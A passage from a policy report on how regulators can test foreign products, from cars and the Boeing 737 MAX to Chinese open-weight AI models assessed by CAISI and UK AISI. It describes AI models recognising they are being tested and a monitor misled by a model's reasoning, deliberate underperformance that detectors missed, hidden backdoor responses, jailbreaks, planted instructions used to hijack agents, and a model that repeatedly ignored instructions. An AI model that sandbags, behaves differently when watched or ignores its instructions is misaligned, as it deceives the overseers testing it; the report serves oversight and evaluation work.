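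Later work has extended this limit in some cases and found ways around it in others. In 2024, Draguns and colleagues extended the idea to the type of network that language models use, with hidden responses that are hard to discover even for a tester who has the weights. The same year, Goldwasser and other colleagues showed that for some kinds of problem a user can remove hidden behaviour without finding it. Christiano and colleagues studied whether a defender could instead recognise a secret input when it arrives. They found an efficient method for decision trees, which are simple models, but showed that under cryptographic assumptions no efficient method works for models in general.

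### The tester's options

#### Unannounced and field tests

An authority can get a car without the manufacturer's help and measure it on ordinary roads, as the West Virginia engineers did with three cars. For an AI service, it can open a customer account under another name and give the model realistic work. The developer then has little chance to prepare a special version for the test.

Road test results vary with weather and traffic, and a short drive seldom includes a rare danger. The EU's road test also has published limits on temperature and driving style, so manufacturers can tune their cars to those limits. Realistic tests of AI agents can endanger outsiders, as the July incident showed. AISI now wants evaluators to justify internet access each time and to watch the tests as they run.

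Hiding the tester's identity is also difficult. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* describes an experiment in which the institute put an AI agent in an isolated environment and tried to conceal its own involvement. The agent named AISI and identified one of its human operators.

#### Private test sets

Secret questions guard against tuning and memorised answers, but they are much less effective against evaluation awareness, because a new question can still look like a test question.

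Secret test questions do not stay secret for long. If the developer runs the model on its own computers, it receives every question the tester sends. The tester can ask the developer to delete the questions but may have no way to check that it did. The authority can avoid this by running the model on its own machines, if the developer will supply a copy.

#### Comparing test records with use

An authority can ask for records of real use and look for the behaviour seen in testing. It can also compare how often the model mentions being tested in real use and in tests. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, OpenAI found remarks about being in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic. If the same model makes such remarks much more often in a test, the test is probably not a good imitation of real work.

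The developer normally holds these records, and privacy law may restrict what it can share. Searches can also miss incidents. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of cyber tests and found three incidents, but overlooked a set that contained a fourth. It then widened the search to about 481 million records, mainly from testing and training, and found no others as serious. One of its automated monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident in any case, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated.

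#### Examining the model's internals

Researchers with access to the weights can look for internal activity that appears when a model recognises a test, suppress it, and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Anthropic did this with its Sonnet 4.5 model in 2025, and the model misbehaved somewhat more. This method gives more direct evidence than the model's own remarks, although suppressing one signal can disturb others.

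The methods are still unreliable. In its study of the four incidents, Anthropic said the internal evidence only "weakly suggested" a mismatch between what Mythos 5 wrote and its internal state. AISI tried ten methods, some of which used model internals, to detect models that deliberately underperform. The testers could not reliably tell those models from honest ones, even though colleagues had built the models for the exercise.

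A host regulator can run this experiment itself on an open-weight model, but for a closed model it has to ask the developer to run the experiment or to let the regulator's specialists run it on site.

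## Setting conditions, withdrawing approval and refusing products by origin

If a host regulator still doubts after all its tests that a product is safe enough for unrestricted use, it can approve the product for a narrower use and monitor the results. It can then relax the restrictions or withdraw the approval as evidence comes in.

In August 2023, after several incidents involving Cruise's driverless taxis in San Francisco, California's Department of Motor Vehicles had the company halve its fleet, to at most 50 taxis by day and 150 at night. On 24 October, three weeks after a Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian, the department suspended the company's driverless permits. It said that the taxis were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

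### Matching the condition to the doubt

A good condition limits the harm that could come from whatever the regulator doesn't know.

| What the regulator doubts | Condition | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign test results apply to local roads or patients | Allow use only where there is local evidence | The product fails to notice that it has left the permitted area |
| The product fails gently | Lower the maximum speed | Some failures are serious at any speed |
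| Serious failures are rare | Cap the fleet or the number of users | A small fleet reveals the failure rate slowly |
| Users understand the product's limits | Allow only trained users | Users forget their training or ignore it |
| The software can cope alone | Require a human supervisor | The supervisor stops paying attention |
| Somebody will answer for harm | Require a legally responsible local company | The company can't pay for the harm |
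| Problems will come to light | Demand incident reports | The company misses incidents or hides them |
| The next version will be as safe | Demand notice of updates | The company considers an important change too minor to mention |

Restricting where a product can be used suits products whose evidence comes from somewhere else. The MHRA could restrict the American X-ray program to specialist clinics, where half its flags would be correct, until somebody has tested it in British screening.

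Limits on speed can be temporary too. UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane-keeping, adopted in 2020, originally limited the systems to 60 km/h. An amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h from 2023. A car at 60 km/h has about a fifth of the kinetic energy it has at 130 km/h, so the early systems could do much less damage while authorities gained experience with them.

A fleet cap limits the total harm even if the regulator is badly wrong about the product. Suppose a system seriously injures someone every 10 million km. If 10,000 cars each drive 15,000 km a year, the regulator should expect 15 serious injuries a year. With 500 cars, it should expect fewer than one. But the smaller fleet takes 20 times as long to produce the same evidence.

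A human supervisor can correct the software's mistakes only while watching. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. American crash investigators found that the operator behind the wheel had been looking at a phone. An authority that requires a supervisor therefore also needs evidence about the supervisor, such as how long people stay alert and how quickly they take over.

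Local representatives vary in how much responsibility they carry. The US agent that the FDA requires of foreign device makers mainly handles communication. Under the EU's device regulation, a foreign manufacturer's representative can be liable alongside the manufacturer for a defective device if the manufacturer has failed in its duties. That gives the representative a reason to ask questions before a product goes on sale. A shell company with no money would have less reason to ask, so the regulator should also require insurance.

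Several approvals already include incident reporting. Tesla, for example, sends RDW monthly reports, and UN Regulation No. 185 will require in-service monitoring. Notice of an update is most useful if it gives the authority time to test the new version. Notice on release day only helps investigators work out afterwards which version was running.

Conditions also carry a political risk, because an authority may use them to approve a product it should refuse. Once thousands of people have bought the car, withdrawing approval will anger them as well as the manufacturer. It is easier to agree before sale on what evidence is needed to lift each condition and how many incidents would lead to a suspension.

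### A suspension rule in numbers

Suppose the regulator will tolerate one reportable incident per 2 million km, and the fleet drives 24 million km in a quarter. A system exactly at the limit would have 12 incidents per quarter on average, but the number would vary by luck. If the incidents are independent, the chance of exactly k of them follows the Poisson distribution:

P(k) = e⁻¹² × 12ᵏ / k!

If an acceptable system averages 12 incidents a quarter, a regulator that suspended approval at 13 would suspend it by chance in 42% of quarters. Raising the threshold to 19 cuts the false alarm rate to about 4%. If the true rate doubled to 24 incidents a quarter, the count would still reach 19 in about 87% of quarters.

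The next table shows how this rule performs when the circumstances change.

| Situation | Reports expected at the acceptable rate | Suspend at | False alarms | Chance of catching a doubled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every incident reported | 12 | 19 | 4% | 87% |
| A quarter go unreported, and the regulator doesn't know | 9 | 19 | 0.2% | 44% |
| Half go unreported, and the regulator doesn't know | 6 | 19 | Almost none | 4% |
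| Half go unreported, and the regulator lowers the threshold | 6 | 11 | 4% | 65% |
| Fleet capped at a quarter of the size | 3 | 7 | 3% | 39% |
| Twelve quarterly checks with a stricter threshold | 12 each quarter | 23 | 4% over three years | 61% each quarter |

#### Under-reporting

If the company reports only half its incidents, a system with twice the acceptable incident rate produces 12 reports, the same number as an acceptable system with full reporting. The regulator can lower the threshold if it knows how much is missing, but it is still less able to detect a dangerous system because it has fewer reports.

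The rule also gives the company a reason to hide incidents. A manufacturer with 18 reports near the end of the quarter has a lot to lose by filing another. The penalty for concealment has to be worse than a suspension, and the regulator needs another source, such as police or insurance records, to estimate how many incidents go unreported. For example, the regulator could take 50 crashes from police files and count how many the company had reported.

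#### Repeated checks

The 4% false alarm rate is for a single quarter. Over twelve quarters, an acceptable system has about a 37% chance of reaching 19 incidents in at least one quarter. Raising the threshold to 23 lowers the chance of a false alarm over the three years to about 4%, but the chance of detecting a doubled incident rate is then only 61% in any one quarter, though about 85% within two quarters.

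When a system reaches the threshold, the authority could restore the previous software version or lower the speed limit while it investigates, instead of banning the system permanently. If the first response is mild and easy to reverse, the authority can tolerate more false alarms and use a lower threshold.

#### Rare disasters

A regulator would act before a type of aircraft had crashed 19 times. Suppose a new type is expected to have 0.1 fatal crashes in its first two years. If that estimate is right, the chance of two or more is about 1 in 200. Two fatal crashes are therefore strong evidence of a fault, even before anyone has found the cause.

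### Crash reporting in the United States

Cars in the United States do not need type approval, so NHTSA depends heavily on finding defects after sale. Since 2021 it has ordered named companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems or driver assistance systems. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect in June 2025 and runs until April 2028. It applied to 106 companies in May 2026, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026).

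A company must report a crash within five days of hearing about it if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, the five-day rule also applies if a vehicle had to be towed. The company reports less serious crashes involving these systems monthly, but can leave out some with damage of $1,000 or less, mainly those in which another vehicle hit the automated one.

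Two definitions make crashes harder to hide. A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, even if the software handed over control at the last moment. The company must also report on the basis of an allegation, even one in a newspaper, without waiting to verify it. If it reports late or untruthfully, NHTSA can seek up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

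#### What companies may withhold

Companies must give NHTSA all the required information, but they may ask it to keep three items from the public:

- the version of the driving system
- whether the vehicle was within the limits the system was designed for
- the written account of the crash

*Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes how much public crash reports can leave out. In October 2025, two Tesla Model 3s stopped in live freeway lanes, one in Florida and one in Arizona. Other vehicles hit them from behind, and both drivers died. Tesla's reports confirmed that a driver assistance system was on in both cars, but Tesla withheld all three items from the public versions. A European official reading those versions could not tell whether the software resembled the version sold in Europe or whether it had caused the cars to stop.

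That official couldn't get the missing details from NHTSA either. NHTSA says federal law forbids it from releasing confidential business information to third parties, including American state governments. A host regulator that wants the full reports should therefore require them from the manufacturer as a condition of approval.

#### What the reports can't measure

The order doesn't require companies to report how far their vehicles drive, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. The suspension rule above would not work with this data, because the regulator couldn't calculate how many incidents to expect. NHTSA can ask for mileage once it opens an investigation. It describes the order as an early warning of defects and says it was not designed for comparing companies.

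Raw crash counts would be misleading. NHTSA expects about 5,400 initial crash reports a year for automated driving systems and 3,700 for driver assistance, even though far more cars have driver assistance. Companies have to report many minor crashes involving automated driving systems, and the operators of these systems normally monitor every vehicle. The maker of a privately owned car may never hear about some of its crashes.

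The 2025 order also dropped the requirement for companies to file a monthly report when they have had no crashes, so a missing report can now mean either that there were no crashes or that the company failed to report one. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticises another change, which means companies no longer have to report driver assistance crashes that lead only to a tow-away. The consumer group also said the agency had missed a chance to address under-reporting.

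In May 2026 NHTSA rejected proposals to require reports of near misses and independent checks of the data. It argued that checks would delay reports it needs while the evidence is fresh, and that it already compares the reports with police records, news stories and complaints. This is a reasonable defence of the five-day report, but NHTSA could still check a sample of reports later. It plans to write the order into permanent regulations, and that would be a good time to add such checks and collect mileage data.

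### The Boeing 737 MAX

A host regulator sometimes has to stop trusting the home regulator as well as the product, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019.

An airliner's home regulator certifies a new design, and authorities elsewhere usually validate that certificate by examining selected features closely and relying on the home regulator for the rest. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the 737 MAX in March 2017, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) validated the certificate the same month. The FAA had delegated much of its certification work to Boeing employees.

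The aircraft had new software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without pilot input and acted on the reading of a single sensor. On 29 October 2018, a faulty reading triggered the software repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

In December 2018 an FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the Boeing 737 MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA had reminded pilots how to respond to the fault, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a similar failure, killing 157 people. The estimate became public at a congressional hearing in December 2019.

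China grounded the aircraft the next day, and Britain and EASA followed on 12 March. That evening the FAA said it still saw no basis for a grounding. It grounded the aircraft on 13 March, after new satellite data showed similarities between the two flights. The foreign authorities had acted sooner, without fully understanding the cause, because two crashes of a new aircraft in five months were unlikely to be a coincidence.

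Later investigations showed that the foreign authorities had relied on weak evidence. A panel that included nine foreign authorities concluded in October 2019 that Boeing had never evaluated MCAS as a complete system in its certification documents. In a settlement with American prosecutors in January 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. EASA had relied on the FAA, which had relied on Boeing, so the gaps in what Boeing evaluated and disclosed affected both regulators.

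#### Europe's demands

EASA set four conditions for letting the aircraft fly again:

1. EASA would approve Boeing's design changes itself, without delegating any of this to the FAA.
2. It would carry out a wider, independent review of the design.
3. Investigators had to understand the two accidents well enough.
4. Pilots had to receive adequate training.

EASA's own pilots flew the modified aircraft in September 2020. The FAA lifted its grounding on 18 November, and EASA followed on 27 January 2021 with some additional requirements. EASA let pilots disconnect a false stall warning that could distract them, and temporarily barred autopilot use for certain high-precision landings. Boeing also agreed to develop a more reliable way to measure the angle of attack, false readings of which had triggered MCAS. Canada ran its own review and approved the aircraft in January 2021. China did not approve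 it until December 2021, and Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023.

EASA's independent review kept the 737 MAX grounded in Europe only ten weeks longer than in the United States, because EASA did much of its work while the FAA was doing its own. EASA could do this because it still had engineers and test pilots who understood the aircraft. An authority without them could have grounded the 737 MAX just as quickly, but it would have had to ask someone else whether the repair was good enough.

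### Refusing a product because of its origin

A government can also refuse a product because of who controls its developer, without finding a fault in the product. The United States did this with Russian antivirus software in 2024 and with Chinese and Russian vehicle technology in 2025.

Both decisions used powers over information and communications technology that date from a 2019 presidential order. The Commerce Department can prohibit a transaction if the technology comes from a company owned by, controlled by, or subject to the jurisdiction or direction of a foreign adversary, and the transaction poses an undue or unacceptable risk, such as sabotage or a threat to national security. The list of foreign adversaries includes China and Russia.

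#### Kaspersky

On 20 June 2024 the US Department of Commerce prohibited the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software and other cyber security products in the United States. New sales had to stop by 20 July and updates by 29 September, and the prohibition has no end date. Existing customers could legally keep the software, but an antivirus program without updates soon stops recognising new threats. Kaspersky closed its American business.

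According to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, the department found an unacceptable risk because Russian law could compel Kaspersky to cooperate with the intelligence services, and antivirus software has privileged access to users' computers. This reasoning did not depend on how well the software worked. Kaspersky had offered to let an independent third party verify its products, but the department did not accept this as a solution. Britain, by contrast, had allowed Huawei equipment for years while inspectors in Banbury read its source code.

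#### The connected-vehicle rule

In January 2025 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule covering the equipment that lets a car communicate with the outside world and the software that lets it drive itself. The rule applies to vehicles under 10,001 pounds, which include nearly all passenger cars. BIS's *Connected Vehicles* explains that companies from China or Russia may be compelled to share data or allow remote access to cars in the United States.

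The software restrictions begin with model year 2027, and the hardware restrictions with model year 2030. According to BIS, manufacturers with sufficient ties to either country also can't sell new connected cars that contain the covered technology, even if they build them in America. The rule exempts vehicles already on the road. BIS has issued three general authorisations that narrow the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Import Ban on Connected Vehicles Narrowed with General Authorizations*.

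At least 60 days before the first import or sale of each model year, manufacturers and importers must file declarations that they have checked their supply chains (DLA Piper, 2026). The government therefore still has to rely on what companies tell it about their development. It can be hard to establish who wrote each part of a carmaker's software if the supplier used several subcontractors.

A company that falls under the rule can apply for a specific authorisation. Volvo, which the Chinese company Geely controls, announced on 26 May 2026 that it had received one (Volvo Cars, 2026). *US cranks up pressure on China EVs with Polestar ban* (Mannes and Shepardson) reports that a month later the department refused Polestar, another Geely-controlled brand, an authorisation, and that Polestar must stop selling cars in America from model year 2027.

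Nedelea notes in *The U.S. Let Volvo Keep Selling Cars. Polestar Got A No* that the Volvo EX90 and the Polestar 3 are built on the same assembly line in South Carolina and, according to Polestar, run the same software. If Polestar is right, a product test could hardly have justified letting Volvo keep selling cars while refusing Polestar. The department may have had good reasons related to how each company is run, but without published reasons, other manufacturers can't tell what they would need to change.

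#### The bill in Congress

Congress may soon replace the rule with something stricter. On 2 December 2026, leading members of both parties announced a deal on the Connected Vehicle Security Act, which would ban the import, manufacture and sale of Chinese connected vehicles for at least 15 years. The Commerce Department could then extend the ban five years at a time. According to Stumpf's *America Is Getting Closer To Banning Chinese Cars Until At Least 2042*, the House plans to vote in the week after the announcement, and the bill needs a two-thirds majority there. The Senate would still have to pass it and the president would have to sign it.

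A version under discussion in November could have banned any carmaker with more than 15% Chinese ownership. Chinese investors own nearly 20% of Mercedes-Benz, although Nedelea reports that lawmakers might exempt the company. An ownership threshold is easy to apply, but a minority shareholder in a German company has much less power over its software than a government has over a company in its own territory.

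#### The case for refusing by origin

The best argument for these bans is that no test can show what a foreign government will order a company to do next year. A connected car receives software over the air, so a government could secretly order a manufacturer that had passed every inspection to add a way of tracking drivers or disabling their cars. An authority that tests each update might catch the change before it was used, but a deliberately hidden function could be impossible to find by testing, as Goldwasser and colleagues proved for some systems.

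Conditions work poorly against this threat too. A suspension rule takes effect only after harm has happened, which would be too late if a hostile government disabled a million cars in one day. A local representative can pay compensation but can't stop an order that the parent company is legally bound to obey.

This argument is strongest for products that can be accessed remotely and could do great damage. It is weaker for products such as Chinese tyres, which Beijing can't control remotely. The argument is also stronger where the developer's government can compel secret cooperation and the developer has no effective right of appeal.

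#### The case against it

A rule based on origin excludes safe products along with dangerous ones, and buyers lose access to cheaper or better cars. It can also protect domestic companies from competition. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026) quotes the bill's sponsors on both data collection and unfair trade. According to CBS News' *American automakers urge Congress to ban Chinese vehicle sales in the U.S*, American carmakers support a ban and cite the data risk, but a ban would also remove a strong competitor. The security concern may still be valid, but these motives are a good reason to ask for evidence.

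Other countries can apply the same reasoning to American products. A 2018 US law lets American authorities demand data that American companies store abroad, so a foreign regulator could call an American car or AI service a risk. In 2023, after a security review, China barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying chips from the American chipmaker Micron, a decision that many observers saw as retaliation for American export controls.

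A ban by origin also does not cover domestic products. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, accused General Motors of collecting and selling drivers' location data without proper consent. A foreign intelligence service might be able to buy such data even if its country's cars were banned. Limits on what any manufacturer may collect would address that risk and would also apply to Chinese cars.

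China's treatment of Tesla shows there are options short of a ban. In 2021 Chinese authorities barred Teslas from some military and government sites over concerns about their cameras. Tesla stored the data from its Chinese cars inside China, and in 2024 an industry body announced that its Shanghai-built models had met the country's data security requirements. Some sites then lifted their restrictions. Storing data locally reduces the risk of spying but does little to prevent sabotage, because the manufacturer can still send updates.

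#### Models that people have already downloaded

Just Security discusses using the same powers against Chinese AI models. The government could name particular developers, as it did with Kaspersky, or define a prohibited category, as it did with connected vehicles. Either way, it could stop American companies from offering the models to customers or sending requests to servers in China.

However, it could not recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. A car manufacturer can disable a faulty feature remotely, and an antivirus program becomes much less useful without updates, but a downloaded model keeps working. Its developer can publish a safer version but cannot make anyone install it. Reporting duties are also hard to enforce, because the developer may not know who is using the model.

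The argument about foreign control is also weaker for these models. If an American company runs one on its own computers and cuts it off from outside networks, the developer can't change it or collect the company's data. The model could still have been unsafe, or contained a hidden response, when the company downloaded it. A regulator can at least test the same file that users have, and it needs to do so early because restrictions will have less effect once the model is widely used.

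## Testing a foreign AI model without the developer's help

The Beijing company Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. By 8 July, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had finished assessing it. CAISI is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute. It has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but most of its published work on Chinese models was done under the old name.

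The American developers Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let CAISI examine their models before release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). To test GLM-5.2, CAISI used the files that Z.ai had published.

### How CAISI tested GLM-5.2

A tester needs a copy of the model that runs properly. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the testers downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, ran them on CAISI's own cloud servers and sent no questions to Z.ai's service. They used a compressed version because Z.ai appears to serve that version to its customers. They then reproduced Z.ai's published results on two tests, one in science and one in mathematics. Without this check, a low score might only reflect a mistake in the setup. For example, CAISI's mathematics scores were 5–10%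 lower when it left out a prompt that Z.ai supplies.

The testers must also choose benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A developer may have trained its model on the public ones, so CAISI adds some of its own. One of these is PortBench, a private benchmark in which the model must rewrite a program in another programming language. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability. GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, while Opus 4.8 scored 61%.

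Test results can also depend on the language of the questions. In late 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from another Beijing company, Moonshot AI. Its answers agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese, but only 7% in English. An authority that tested only in English would have underestimated how often its Chinese-speaking residents would read answers that agreed with those talking points.

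For longer tasks, testers run the model as an agent. A program gives the model tools, carries out its commands and returns the results until the model finishes or uses up its budget. Every model needs comparable tools and a comparable budget, because a model that can work for longer will usually solve more tasks.

In CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2's safeguards, the model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, even when the testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get around refusals. But it never refused in 10 tasks where it worked as an agent building exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a security flaw. Its refusals seem to depend on whether a request sounds malicious. An authority that tried only the 30 requests would have overestimated the safeguards.

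The testers also hid instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents to see whether the instructions could hijack the agent. None of the publicly known attacks succeeded. When a program searched for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones.

Finally, CAISI compared the results with those of other models and judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier.

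### Testing with the weights

A government that can only use a model through the developer's service could run many of the same tests, but it would have less control over them.

| What the tester wants to do | With remote access | With downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the questions secret | The developer's computers receive every question | The questions stay on the tester's computers |
| Test one fixed version | The developer can change the model between tests | The tester keeps its own copy |
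| Avoid special treatment | The developer may recognise the account | The developer can't see the test |
| Find out how easily safeguards come off | The tester can only vary its requests | The tester can also retrain the model |
| Study the model's internal activity | The developer has to help | The tester's own specialists can do it |
| Let another country repeat the test | The developer has to keep the same version available | Anyone with enough computing power can repeat it |

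CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its built-in refusals in place, although anyone who downloads the weights can remove them. It therefore describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

Tests of the weights can also mislead a regulator about the developer's online service, because the developer can add filters and standing instructions there. CAISI warns that tests through Z.ai's service might give different results, especially on safeguards. A regulator deciding about a Chinese chatbot app should test the app, while one deciding whether hospitals may run the downloaded model on their own servers should test the weights.

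Timing is a bigger problem. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back its weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). During such a delay, a foreign government has at most remote access unless the developer gives it a private copy. Otherwise, its best chance to test the model comes when the weights are released, and by then the developer can no longer withdraw them. A regulator that wants to influence the release should ask for a copy during the delay.

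### The DeepSeek evaluations

In September 2025, CAISI's first large published study of Chinese models compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

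These figures matter most to a company that wants to build a customer service agent on the model. A better jailbreak score would have offered little protection against a determined criminal, who could download the model and remove the refusals. The ratio of 12 is also hard to use without the underlying rates, since 12% against 1% would be a very different problem from 96% against 8%.

#### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the eight-month gap

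In April 2026, CAISI tested the next major model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's own results put it level with American models about two months old. CAISI (2026) found that it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick ones that made DeepSeek look bad.

| Benchmark | Are the tasks public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
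|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | Yes | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | Yes | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Repairing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | Yes | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Security puzzles (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | Yes | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | Mostly secret | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Rewriting programs (PortBench) | No | 44% | 60% | 78% |

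DeepSeek V4 Pro was well behind both American models on the two sets of secret tasks, as one would expect if DeepSeek had trained it on public questions or tuned it to them. But its widest gap to GPT-5.5 was on the security puzzles, which are public. Another possible explanation is that the science and mathematics tests are too easy to separate good models. The scores alone don't show which explanation is right.

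To turn such results into one number, CAISI uses a method from school testing called item response theory. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. On its published scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high. If DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should have about a 93% chance.

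The method assumes that all models find the same tasks hard. The table gives some reason to doubt this, because DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 at mathematics but clearly lost at rewriting programs. A suite with more mathematics would have produced a shorter lag. The lag also varied by task in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study of cyber skills by Britain's AI Security Institute. On short tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a model released five months earlier, but on a long simulated attack it scored below one released seven months earlier. A regulator should therefore look at the scores for the use it is worried about and treat "eight months behind" as a rough average.

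### The joint test of Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes jointly tested only the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and published their results on 23 July. A government can therefore produce useful evidence within a week.

UK AISI and CAISI could run only some of their usual tests on Kimi K3 because of how the model was hosted, according to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They did not explain how the hosting limited them. The weights were not yet public, so they were presumably using computers they did not control, which would be a good reason to hold back their secret test questions. They estimated the model's overall cyber ability from a single benchmark, so that estimate is less certain than those for the other models.

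#### ExploitBench

ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 recent security flaws in V8, the engine that runs web page code in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model has to build the most powerful exploit it can. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2.

According to CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, the benchmark gives credit for 16 stages, from crashing the program to taking it over, so Kimi K3's score of 32% does not mean that it broke into a third of its targets. At the most serious stage, full code execution, an attacker can run any program on the target. Kimi K3 reached this stage on none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models averaged 20.

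Kimi K3 succeeded on 0 of the 41 flaws, which by the rule of three is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%. Even at that rate, it was clearly far behind models that succeed on half. The calculation treats the 41 flaws as a random sample, but they all come from one well-studied piece of software, so the 7% limit should not be applied to other systems, such as hospital equipment.

Small changes in the setup can also change these scores. In CAISI's own report two weeks earlier, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on the same benchmark, and the joint assessment does not explain the difference. A gap of two or three points between models in different reports may not reflect a real difference between the models.

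#### The simulated company network

The institutes also gave Kimi K3 initial access to a simulated company network of about 20 computers. A complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of its 10 attempts.

One success in 10 suggests a rate of 10%, but the range of plausible rates is very wide. The lower end of a 95% interval is the rate p at which one or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time:

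1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.3%

The upper end is the rate at which no more than one success would happen only 2.5% of the time:

(1 − p)¹⁰ + 10p(1 − p)⁹ = 0.025, so p ≈ 45%

The best model completed 7 of its 10 attempts, and Kimi K3 completed one. If the two models were equally good, Kimi K3 would get one or none of their eight combined successes about 1% of the time. The test is therefore fairly strong evidence that Kimi K3 is worse than the best model, but it doesn't establish how often Kimi K3 would succeed.

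An attacker can also try more than once. If the true success rate is 0.3%, an attacker making ten attempts would succeed at least once about 2.5% of the time. At 10%, that rises to 65%, and at 45% at least one success is almost certain. Further attempts are cheap, as UK AISI estimates that a full-length run on this network with GLM-5.2 costs about $46. Ten runs are therefore too few for a regulator that needs to know whether an attack is practical, and another 90 would have been a good use of public money.

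The simulated network was easier to attack than a well-run real one. It had no defenders, the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers had built in a route to the goal. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended business systems when somebody directs it to and gives it initial access.

The institutes tested the American models with their outer safeguards switched off, to measure the most they could do, but ordinary customers get them with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. Kimi K3 could therefore be more useful to a criminal than an American model that did better in the tests.

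#### Later models

Moonshot later released Kimi K3's weights under its own licence, according to TechInformed. UK AISI had planned to test the model again after the release, on the same basis as other open-weight models. If a regulator can get results from a downloaded copy, it should prefer them to the July figures.

Even good test results go out of date quickly. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 five weeks after CAISI finished testing GLM-5.2. In October, the security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once, the best result it had recorded for an openly available model. In separate tests, the model also repeatedly ignored instructions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

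UK AISI also thinks its method slightly underestimates what open-weight models can do, because the institute made no special effort to improve their performance. People who download a model can spend months finding better ways to use it, so a regulator should treat the published scores as a minimum.

### What the tests leave unknown

None of these tests shows what a developer trained its model on. According to Just Security, White House official Michael Kratsios has said that Moonshot built Kimi K3 by training it on the output of Anthropic's Fable 5, but test scores can't confirm or refute that.

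The developer's internal test results would also be valuable. Moonshot may have run similar attacks a thousand times and so know the success rate, which the two governments could only place between 0.3% and 45%. Z.ai published no results of its own on cyberattacks, hijacking or safeguards for GLM-5.2. It may not have run such tests, or it may have withheld poor results.

Outsiders also can't test a version that the developer hasn't released. A company may already use a stronger model internally and may base its next product on that model. An authority that knew about the model could prepare, for example by warning hospitals and power companies to repair their systems before the release.

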